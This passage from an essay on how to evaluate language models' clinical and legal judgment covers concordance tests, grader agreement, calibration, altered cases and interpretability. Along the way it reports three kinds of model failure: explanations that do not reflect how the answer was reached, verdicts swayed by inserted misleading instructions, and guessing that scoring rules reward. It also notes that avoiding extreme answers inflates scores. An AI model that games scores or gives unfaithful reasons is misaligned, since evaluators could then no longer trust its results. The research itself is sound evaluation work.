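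A perfect score on such a test would require always choosing the majority's answer, which hardly any expert does. A panellist picked at random would score, on average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 on this item, or about 0.77. A model's score therefore means little until we compare it with doctors' scores on the same items.

Liam McCoy and colleagues made that comparison in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, published in NEJM AI in 2025. They put together 750 items from ten international collections, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared ten language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who are fully qualified specialists. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek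 R1 55.5%, and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models built to reason step by step matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but did not match senior residents or attending physicians.

All the models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. Much of the trouble was overconfidence. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, especially the reasoning models. In about 30% of the items, the new information was a red herring. McCoy told The Gateway, in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, that the models treated such information as significant about 90% of the time.

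This looks like a failure in the first two marks of judgment, seeing what matters and weighing evidence, but it may be partly a product of the scoring. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, had already shown that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. Candidates could greatly raise their scores by never using the ends. In the test they reanalysed, someone who answered "unchanged" to every item would have beaten most of the candidates who took it honestly.

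Lineberry and colleagues also found logical inconsistencies in the scoring key. For example, if five experts on a hypothetical panel think a finding makes a disease more likely and five think it makes it less likely, both answers earn full marks although they contradict each other, and "unchanged" earns nothing although it lies between them. They added that earlier studies had mostly ignored the chance that a different panel would produce a different key, and they advised against this scoring method altogether.

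Lubarsky and colleagues, who work on the test themselves, replied with data from three other exams. Lineberry's panel had only eight members, and a stable key needs at least 15 for high-stakes exams. With larger panels, answering "unchanged" throughout scored between 52% and 53%, below the average candidate's score on all three exams. But it beat random guessing, and on one exam it slightly beat the average medical student's score. Lubarsky and colleagues accepted that this was a significant threat to the test's validity.

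Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 52.1%, about what a candidate could have earned on Lubarsky's three exams without reading the questions. The comparison is rough because the items were different, but it suggests that a model could score considerably higher after a single instruction to avoid extreme answers, without understanding any patient better.

To remedy this, Lubarsky and colleagues proposed limiting the items on which "unchanged" is the panel's favourite answer. In one exam, cutting these to below 7% made the trick useless. But those are the items that test whether a candidate can recognise irrelevant information, which is where McCoy's models did worst. With fewer of them, the test would be harder to game but would measure less of what matters.

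Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, has a more basic objection to the scoring, which he considers a mild form of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. The panellists never have to defend their answers, so a candidate who sides with the minority loses credit without learning why. He also doubts that "unchanged" is ever strictly correct, because information that doesn't bear directly on one diagnosis may change the probability of a rival one, and the probabilities have to add up to 1.

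Defenders can reply that the test was never meant to reveal the truth. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, say only that close agreement with the panel lets one infer that a test-taker uses information well. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians to score training in 2026, likewise describes its scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an outside standard. When research doesn't settle a question, the range of answers that experienced doctors give is useful evidence about which answers are defensible. It is much weaker evidence about which is best, because concordance tests, like imitation games, reward copying the bad habits that experts share.

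Custers's point about probability also partly excuses the models. Someone who takes the scale literally might slightly change a hypothesis's probability after almost any new information, where a doctor would say "unchanged" and mean "not enough to matter". But this doesn't excuse the models' extreme answers, so their overconfidence seems a sounder finding than their exact distance from the doctors.

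Evaluators could learn more by also asking test-takers for their reasons. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020) had 209 medical students explain each answer in writing, and compared the explanations with the panel's. They could then count how many credited answers came from correct reasoning and how many uncredited ones came from faulty reasoning. A model could take the same test, although its written explanation might not describe how it reached the answer.

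The newest models in McCoy's study date from the first half of 2025, so the scores don't show how well today's models would do. A later study with a different method found a related weakness. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on 21 models, including GPT-5. The models were increasingly accurate when they had all the clinical information, but still underperformed at listing the possible diagnoses when information was missing.

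### Scoring without an answer key

Another method does without a panel. David Weiss and James Shanteau, whose review of expert performance Kahneman and Klein drew on, proposed it in the early 2000s and named it the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, partly after the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert must at least be able to tell different cases apart and treat the same case alike. The judge sees each case more than once, and

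ratio = discrimination between different cases / inconsistency on repeated cases

Suppose two doctors each estimate the five-year risk of a new clot for three patients, then repeat their estimates a month later. The first doctor gives 4% and 6% for one patient, 14% and 16% for the next, and 24% and 26% for the last. Her averages for the three patients are 5, 15 and 25, which have a variance of 100. Her repeated answers for each patient have a variance of 2, so the ratio of the first variance to the second is 50. The second doctor gives 5% and 15%, then 10% and 20%, then 15% and 25%. His averages have a variance of 25 and his repeated answers a variance of 50, so his ratio is 0.5. The second doctor's estimates are mostly noise, and we can tell this without knowing the patients' true risks.

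A judge can be consistently wrong and still get a high ratio. For example, a doctor who estimated clot risk from the patient's shoe size would get one. A high ratio is therefore only a minimum requirement, though a low one is strong evidence against a judge.

Machines make this weakness worse. A version of Block's lookup table that gave one fixed reply to each case would have no inconsistency, so its ratio would be infinite. Developers can also set a language model to give nearly the same output whenever it receives the same text. The repeated cases therefore have to differ in wording but keep the same clinical facts. This also helps with doctors, who may remember what they said the first time.

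### How far graders agree

Concordance tests and ratios suit answers on a scale. A letter of advice or a treatment plan needs a grader, and graders disagree as well. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors each award a rubric point 80% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the points by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, which means their agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect.

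Physicians can agree closely when the rubric is specific. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians marked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers on 1,296 criteria, and the average kappa between each physician and the others was 0.81. They agreed almost perfectly on calculations, but noticeably less on whether a recommendation was right or whether the model had applied the evidence properly. Two oncologists in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) agreed on 22 of 25 answers. In all three disagreements, one gave full credit and the other gave partial credit.

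Agreement was lower in two other studies. Three cancer experts in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) agreed on between 69% and 78% of rubric items, depending on their topic. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of experts rescored 30 cases that a first panel had marked. On measures where 1 is perfect agreement, the two panels scored about 0.4 on the main diagnosis, 0.3 on reasoning and safety, and 0.11 to 0.15 on the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings.

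Across these studies, graders agree when they check facts but disagree when they assess judgment. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 49 studies that used language models as graders. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documents and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Physicians agreed with each other on complex reasoning about as well as they agreed with the models.

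Some developers treat this as a reason to replace the human graders, and in the inpatient study a jury of language models did agree with the first panel more closely than the second panel did. But Li and colleagues point out that a grader trained on the same data as the model it marks will have the same gaps. If neither model has learned about a dangerous drug interaction, the grader will pass an answer that misses it. In 36 of the 49 studies, researchers had not tested their graders for any kind of bias.

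Random disagreement between human graders averages out over a few hundred answers, so the ranking of the models will be fairly reliable even though the mark on any one answer is not. A preference that all the graders share remains however many answers they mark.

### EuroExec

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026), a large study outside medicine, illustrates both points. It had 47 experts write 413 tasks based on business cases they had worked on, such as a staffing decision in Germany that has to go through a works council. For each task, the expert also wrote a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should do. Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. A model "solved" a task if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on a general rubric covering matters such as reasoning and communication.

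Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 51.3%, and the other four models solved between 18% and 34%. On 33 of the tasks, the experts who set the question also wrote an answer. Graders judged 92.4% of these answers to have solved the task, and ranked them above every model's answer 74% of the time.

The graders agreed only weakly. Arnal and colleagues measured how similarly two graders ranked the same answers, on a scale where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical, and got between 0.34 and 0.43. Ignoring ties, two graders put a given pair of answers in the same order only about 70% of the time. The overall ranking of the models was still reliable, and about 100 questions would have been enough to establish it.

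The gap between humans and models is harder to interpret because the experts who wrote the human answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. The experts met 94.9% of the checklist points and Fable 5 met 61.9%. On the general rubric, which the experts did not tailor to their own questions, the scores were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14. However, those two scores come from different sets of tasks.

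The team's task selection also put the models at a disadvantage. Before a task could enter the benchmark, its writer had to test it on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and revise the question or the checklist until that model met no more than 60% of the points. This took about 30 attempts on average. The team did not screen for tasks that people found hard. A law firm would also find a large gap if it kept only the questions its trainee got wrong and then compared other trainees with the partner who had set them.

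The blind rankings are better evidence that the experts outperformed the models. With seven answers per task, an expert's answer would rank first about 14% of the time by luck, but the experts' answers ranked first 74% of the time. The graders could see the checklists, which may have influenced their preferences, but probably not enough to explain that difference. So the study is fair evidence that experienced executives wrote better advice on these tasks than the models of mid-2026. It does not show that the models trail by anything close to the gap between 57% and 92%. A fairer version would use answers from experts who had never seen the checklist.

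### Knowing how much to trust an answer

A professional who is sometimes wrong is much safer if she knows when she is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right. Confidence is commonly scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

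Suppose three doctors each answer ten questions and get seven right. The first says she is 95% sure every time. Her Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. The second says 70% every time, which is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The third says 90% on the seven he gets right and 40% on the three he gets wrong, and scores 0.055. He is the most useful colleague because his doubts show which answers to check. The second doctor's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which three answers are wrong.

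Language models of 2024 were poor at judging how likely their answers were to be right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) gave 12 models 655 exam questions, each in three wordings, and asked how confident they were in their answers. On average they were 76.1% confident when right and 74.4% confident when wrong, so their confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes. The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and about 76% confident, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and 63% confident. Even GPT-4o was just five percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

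Results from 2025 are mixed and seem to depend on the kind of question. Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, in *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, used 702 multiple-choice questions and found that Claude Opus 4's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about two percentage points on average. But *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found leading models overconfident on problems where their accuracy was low. It measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, which the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio cannot detect. Good calibration on familiar exam questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar patients, where a doctor most needs to know that an answer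 is uncertain.

Tests can also encourage overconfidence. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model gains by guessing however unsure it is. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* mentions this incentive in discussing GPT-4o-mini, which was poor at recognising questions that the available evidence could not answer. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. A model that is right with probability p should then answer only if

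p > c / (1 + c)

This rule has the same form as the treatment threshold, with the penalty for a wrong answer, c, as the harm and the one point for a correct answer as the benefit. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. On its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, it takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

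A difference in guessing rate could matter more to a patient than a few points of accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, a model with a guessing rate of 60% would give 240 wrong answers, and one with a rate of 5% would give 20. A benchmark that counts only right answers would give both the same score. The guessing rate has to be read together with accuracy, though, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero.

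Admitting ignorance of a fact is also only a small part of knowing when to defer. The doctor treating the man with chest pain cannot decline to answer, because doing nothing might kill him. She has to judge whether she is sure enough to give the drug, or whether a scan is worth the delay. To test a model on that, an evaluator would have to let it order the scan and lower its score for the time lost.

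## Altered cases, unseen cases and inner workings

A model that recommends scanning the man with chest pain may have weighed his findings, or his vignette may have appeared in its training data. To find out which, evaluators can write cases the model has not seen, change one fact in a case it answers well, show it a colleague's bad advice, or examine its internal workings as it answers.

### Cases the model has not seen

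Developers seldom publish a model's training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for the test questions and have to detect contamination by looking for signs of memory in the answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) checked for this after asking language models to estimate how often various AI agents succeed at Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, since some of the true figures may have been in the models' training data. When the models had information about other agents, GPT-5.1's error was 4.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's was 4.9. When they were asked to recall each figure without that information, the errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points. Models that had memorised the figures should have done about as well without the information.

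The researchers also repeated the main test using only results published after each model's training data ended. The errors grew to 5.3 and 6.7 points, a change small enough to be chance, although the repeat covered only 11 agents for one model and 8 for the other. Medical evaluators could adapt the memory check by deleting every finding from a vignette and leaving only the question and the options. If a model still does well, its answers do not depend on the findings. Evaluators can also use unpublished cases, or compare scores on cases published before and after the model's training data ended.

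The European Court of Human Rights regularly publishes new judgments. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases and asked whether the court had found a violation. They chose judgments published since April 2025 because models in early experiments had memorised cases, especially famous ones. GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it may still have seen some of the chosen judgments.

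On 22 cases, GPT-5.4 was right 77% of the time with each of two sets of instructions and 82% with a third. Predicting a violation every time would also have scored 77%, just one case short of the best result. The study therefore gives no real evidence that the model could forecast these judgments, though 22 cases are too few to rule out a modest ability. Three senior law students who compared the model's reasoning with the court's were more positive. They rated the comprehensiveness of its steps at 3.95 out of 5 when it had little guidance and 4.45 when it had an expert's step-by-step method, but the method did not make its predictions more accurate. The model also worked from facts the court had set out after hearing both sides, so it did not have to find what mattered in a raw case file.

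Evaluators can also make a task new by inventing its facts. *MemoReason* (2026) compares reasoning tasks built on real facts with versions built on fictitious ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 95.7% of the real versions and 92.3% of the fictitious ones. This 3.4-point drop in accuracy raised its error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%, a factor of nearly 1.8. A small drop also does not mean that a model did well on the fictitious tasks. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.4 points but ranked seventh on them.

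New cases are most informative when the usual answer is wrong. *ClinEdge* (2026) consists of 32 real patient cases, chosen for their difficulty and mostly about bones, joints and muscles. Every system it tested failed on the same third of the cases, and answered those as fluently and confidently as the rest. Because the cases are deliberately unusual, the failure rates don't show how often the systems would fail in everyday practice. But the shared failures suggest that a hospital would gain little protection by checking one company's system against another's.

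### Two measures for altered cases

A new case rules out a stored answer, but a model could still get it right from a surface cue such as the word "tearing". Altered cases can expose this. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, define two measures for legal cases that suit medicine equally well:

change alignment = answers that change / cases altered so that the answer should change

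invariance = answers that stay the same / cases altered so that the answer should not change

By this definition, change alignment counts any new answer as a success, even a wrong one, so evaluators should also record how many of the new answers are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 vignettes about chest pain, each asking whether to give a clot-dissolving drug now. It gets 92 right. An evaluator then changes one finding in each vignette so that the right answer reverses, and the model gets 61 right. Finally, the evaluator changes an irrelevant detail in each original vignette, such as the day of the week, and the model repeats its original answer in 90.

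The model got 92 cases right at first, but it can have got at most 61 of those right after the reversal. In the remaining cases, at least 31, it must have given the same answer to both versions, since the only possible answers were yes and no. So at least a third of its original right answers did not depend on the finding that should have decided them, which suggests that the model was often giving the usual answer for that general kind of patient.

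Invariance and sensitivity to relevant changes each mean little without the other. A model that said yes to everything would score 100% on invariance, higher than this model's 90%. A model that answered yes or no at random would change its answer half the time, and so would seem fairly sensitive to relevant changes. The evaluator should also ask some questions twice without changing anything. If the model changes its answer in 8 of 100 such cases, most of the ten changes after the irrelevant edits are probably noise.

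Even then, the score might have fallen from 92 to 61 because the altered cases are harder, as exceptions usually are, or because the edits left some of them ambiguous. Doctors therefore need to take the same test. If their score falls from 95 to 90, the weakness is in the model. If it falls from 90 to 65, either the altered cases are hard or the doctors are retrieving patterns too, as the skin studies suggest they sometimes do. A doctor who sees both versions of a case will spot the difference at once, so the two versions should go to different doctors.

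### How models do on altered cases

The best-known medical study, *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025), changed the answer options but not the patient descriptions. It took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those 68. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

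Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. This standard is too strict, because a candidate can answer the original question by picking the most plausible option, but has to reject every remaining option to answer the new one. Medical students would presumably lose marks too, though the study had no human comparison group. Still, it is hard to believe that a student who scored 81% would drop to 43%. The study is good evidence that some models of early 2025 depended on seeing a familiar answer. It is much weaker evidence of this in DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell by only six questions.

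*CLIR-Bench* (2026) changed the decisive measurements in records that follow patients over time, so that the right answer changed too. Models' answers changed accordingly less than 1.2% of the time. But when the edits were irrelevant, most models did about as badly as random choice. A model that kept giving a stored answer should have done well on those cases, so these models may have been failing to read the measurements at all.

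Irrelevant details can also shift a model's diagnosis towards a different disease. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes hernia cases in which an entry about the patient's skin strengthened a rival diagnosis, such as an allergy. Removing the entry could restore the hernia diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a sentence giving a race and sex to 150 exam questions. Six models, most of them small, changed their answers in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. This figure probably overstates the effect of race and sex, because the sentence also said the patient was 45 unless the question opened with another age, and so described a newborn as 45.

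Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also asked each model for the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. In one case, the correct first dose of heparin, an anticoagulant, for a 50 kg man was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, proposed changing his weight to 100 kg, which correctly doubles the dose. On a question about a bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the patient from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. Some may have had no chance of success, because the researchers chose the target option without regard to how close it was to the original answer. Language models also did the marking. The task is still a good one for both people and machines, because knowing what would change an answer takes more understanding than knowing only the answer.

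Most of this medical work used small or older models. Similar tests of newer models in mathematics and programming have had mixed results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the appearance of maths problems but not their content. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some open models dropped to zero on certain changes. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models had to work out what a program would do. GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on the original inputs but did about a fifth worse on altered ones. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, scored about 97% on both. A near-perfect score on familiar cases therefore does not guarantee robustness, even in a strong model.

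This method suits law because statutes often specify exactly which fact matters. For *JPO* (2026), legal collaborators took 500 criminal cases and changed one fact in each that should flip the outcome, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of a drug. Chen and colleagues built 8,000 controlled criminal cases. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for change alignment and 0.69 for then naming the right statutes. It particularly struggled with similar offences, such as theft and fraud. When a group of similar statutes was relevant, it chose exactly the right ones only 59% of the time. A system that had GPT-5.2 argue both sides and then checked the result with a logic program did so 89% of the time.

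GPT-5.2's invariance in the same study was just 0.06, but the test was much harsher. Chen and colleagues inserted material meant to mislead, such as invented legal authorities and orders to reach a particular verdict. The figure shows how easily someone could manipulate the model, not that an ordinary irrelevant fact would change its answer 94% of the time.

### When a colleague is wrong

Lawyers owe their clients independent judgment, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion gains nothing if it merely repeats the first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep their independence in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 variants of eight models. Variants of the same model could differ in how much step-by-step reasoning they used.

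Each variant first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the vignette alone. It then received the same vignette with a clinician's notes and was told to do its own analysis. Some notes were an expert's and included the right diagnosis. Others imitated an inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis and suggested next steps that could harm the patient.

With the expert's notes, all 21 variants listed the right diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. With the misleading notes, the rate fell by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 variants. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without step-by-step reasoning, but by between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher settings. Gemini 3 Pro's rate did not fall at its high setting.

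The models repeated harmful suggestions more often than wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high settings. Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. Running a model 20 times and keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. In the three models they tested, saying that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of the expert's notes.

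An independent doctor still changes her mind when a colleague points out something she missed, so a model that never changed its answer would pass the test with misleading notes and still have poor judgment. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the right pattern, gaining 9.2 points from the expert's notes and losing none to the misleading ones. But some of any model's gain could come from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. Doctors given the same misleading notes would probably lose some accuracy too, and it is hard to judge a model's losses without knowing how much doctors would lose.

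A colleague's mistake can also reach a model through the patient's file. The systems in *ClinEdge* followed a wrong written history even when the X-ray was correct.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

In all these tests, researchers infer a process from its results. They can also examine the process itself, but it is not written in a form they can simply read, because developers train language models on data instead of programming them line by line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. In medicine, Sim and Chen's *Critique of impure reason* (2025) found surprisingly few studies of how models reason, as opposed to how accurate they are.

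*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at some of its answers.

1. A model computes with units called neurons, and each neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute that approximately reproduces the model's activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept that people recognise.
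2. They labelled features by reading the passages of text in which each was active.
3. For a given question, they calculated how strongly the active features drove each other and the answer. They dropped the weak links and grouped features with related meanings, which left a diagram of the main steps.
4. The diagram describes the substitute, so for the real model it is only a hypothesis. To test it, they suppressed a group of features in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as the diagram predicted.

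In one medical example, a woman of 32 who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to choose the one other symptom the doctor should ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. These are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the question had not named.

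Features for preeclampsia were nevertheless active. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, the main rival explanation, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

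This is good evidence that the model reached its answer through a diagnosis rather than directly from the wording of the question, and that it had an alternative available when that diagnosis was removed. But this was a textbook case, as Lindsey and colleagues say. A student who had memorised that high blood pressure in pregnancy suggests preeclampsia, and that preeclampsia affects vision, would follow the same route. The trace shows that the model used a medically sensible step, but not how it would weigh that step against contrary evidence.

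In another of their traces, a 45-year-old man was tired and short of breath and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, a sensible question for telling heart failure from a heart attack. But the features for a heart attack and related conditions received only weak input from the man's symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. Retrieval and reasoning can also work side by side. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model reached Austin partly by identifying the state as Texas and partly by a shortcut that skipped that step. There may therefore be no simple way to classify an answer as retrieval or reasoning.

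The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried. They chose their examples from the successes, and even those captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

A newer study, *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026), covers more models in less detail. The researchers fed 8,617 hospital discharge notes to 11 open models. Hospital coders had already assigned each note a main diagnosis, which the researchers sorted into 17 broad groups, such as diseases of the circulation. They looked for features that were active on notes from one group and inactive on the rest. For a random pair of notes, one from the group and one from outside it, the best single feature had a 70% to 92% chance of being more active on the note from the group, depending on the model. These features responded more to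 the patient's story than to the name of a disease, and hardly at all to sentences about sport or geography.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the models used this information by artificially strengthening the right group's pattern while a model was classifying a note. The probability of the right answer rose by up to 7.8 percentage points in Qwen models and by 2 points or less in Gemma models. In two of the Gemma models, the effect could have been zero. When three models wrote their own diagnoses, the same intervention added between one and two correct diagnoses per hundred cases.

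In a further experiment, two raters, a trainee surgeon and a medical student, compared pairs of answers to questions about bones and muscles. They preferred the answer with the stronger internal pattern 56% of the time, which chance could explain. In the quarter of pairs where the pattern's strength differed most, they preferred it 76% of the time. These experiments show that models carry usable information about the kind of illness a patient has, but the groups are as broad as hospital departments, which is too broad to inform a decision about whether a roofer should stay on his anticoagulant.

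Such findings can also look more impressive than they are. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) searched three small models for 26 factors that lawyers use in trade secret disputes, such as whether a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. A simple classifier could identify all 26 almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, but another classifier given only the words and word pairs in the passages did nearly as well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models represent the legal ideas or just the phrases that usually express them.

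A model's internal representations can also change as it reads. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), models read fabricated medical evidence in which a toaster was the treatment. After about six mentions, their internal representation of "toaster" looked like that of a real treatment. A doctor reading about a device called the Toaster would also adjust their understanding of the word, but would probably question why the device was in a clinical trial.

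### Stated reasons and real ones

A model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced that answer. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a reader points to an example in which Claude settled on the result of a calculation and then worked out steps that led to it. Grading the process can also produce very different results from grading the answer. On one set of control questions in *ClinEdge*, the systems chose the right option every time, but only 57% of their responses passed when graders also checked how the systems had reached it.

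Legal reasons usually refer to an authority, such as a statute or an earlier case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the authorities they name. They required seven open models to name the authority behind each verdict, then asked about the same facts under an unrelated authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and Article 3 forbids torture, so a model that finds a violation of Article 8 should normally find no violation of Article 3.

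The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. On European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed the verdict only 30% to 77% of the time. Some of that gap is harmless, because the same facts can breach both articles or neither. In another task, the verdict changed at most 22% of the time. However, Sadhu and colleagues had only replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text in place, so a lawyer who read that text could reasonably give the same answer.

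In one set of European cases, rewording the question changed the verdict 14% to 23% of the time, while changing the article did so 31% to 59% of the time. The article therefore seems to have had some influence, but much less than the confident citations would lead a client to expect. The models were small by current standards, and each test used about 30 cases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helps someone predict its answers to similar cases. If it does, the explanation must contain some truth about how the model behaves. The paper concludes that models' explanations do help, and defends them on that basis. Researchers must choose the similar cases carefully, because a prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, to predict whether a model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill,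 one has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

People's explanations have the same weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead infer a plausible cause. Position may have made the last pair feel softer, in which case a shopper who praised its softness gave a sincere and partly true explanation that still left out the main cause.

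An inaccurate explanation therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks judgment, since by that standard many professionals would lack it too. Stated reasons are also useful whether or not they led to the conclusion. An experienced auditor can read a colleague's record and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, even if the colleague began with a hunch.

But that check doesn't show what the colleague, or a model, will do with the next case. Suppose a lawyer or a model writes a letter advising the woman with the late brother not to send the buyout notice because of what it would do to their mother. An evaluator can remove the mother from the facts and ask again. If the advice stays the same and the stated reason is now the customers, the mother probably had little influence on the original advice.

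## What medical evaluations have shown

For several years, the usual evidence that language models were good at medicine was their scores on licensing exams. Models were close to the pass mark a few years ago, and the best ones now routinely exceed 90% on questions where medical students average 59.3%, according to the medical website Peter Attia MD. So many models now score near the top that the exams barely distinguish between them, and Bedi and colleagues' results with altered questions suggest that some models scored well partly because the answer options were familiar. Studies that give models open-ended cases and compare them with doctors are more informative about judgment.

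### Six experiments with o1

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published an unusually broad comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science* in April 2026. They ran six experiments with o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI models from late 2024 that reason step by step before answering. Newer models have replaced both and may not have any weaknesses the experiments found.

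One experiment tested o1-preview on 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor works through a difficult case for an audience. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. It was also asked which tests to order next. Two physicians compared its plan with what the patient's doctors had done and judged its choice correct in 87.5% of cases.

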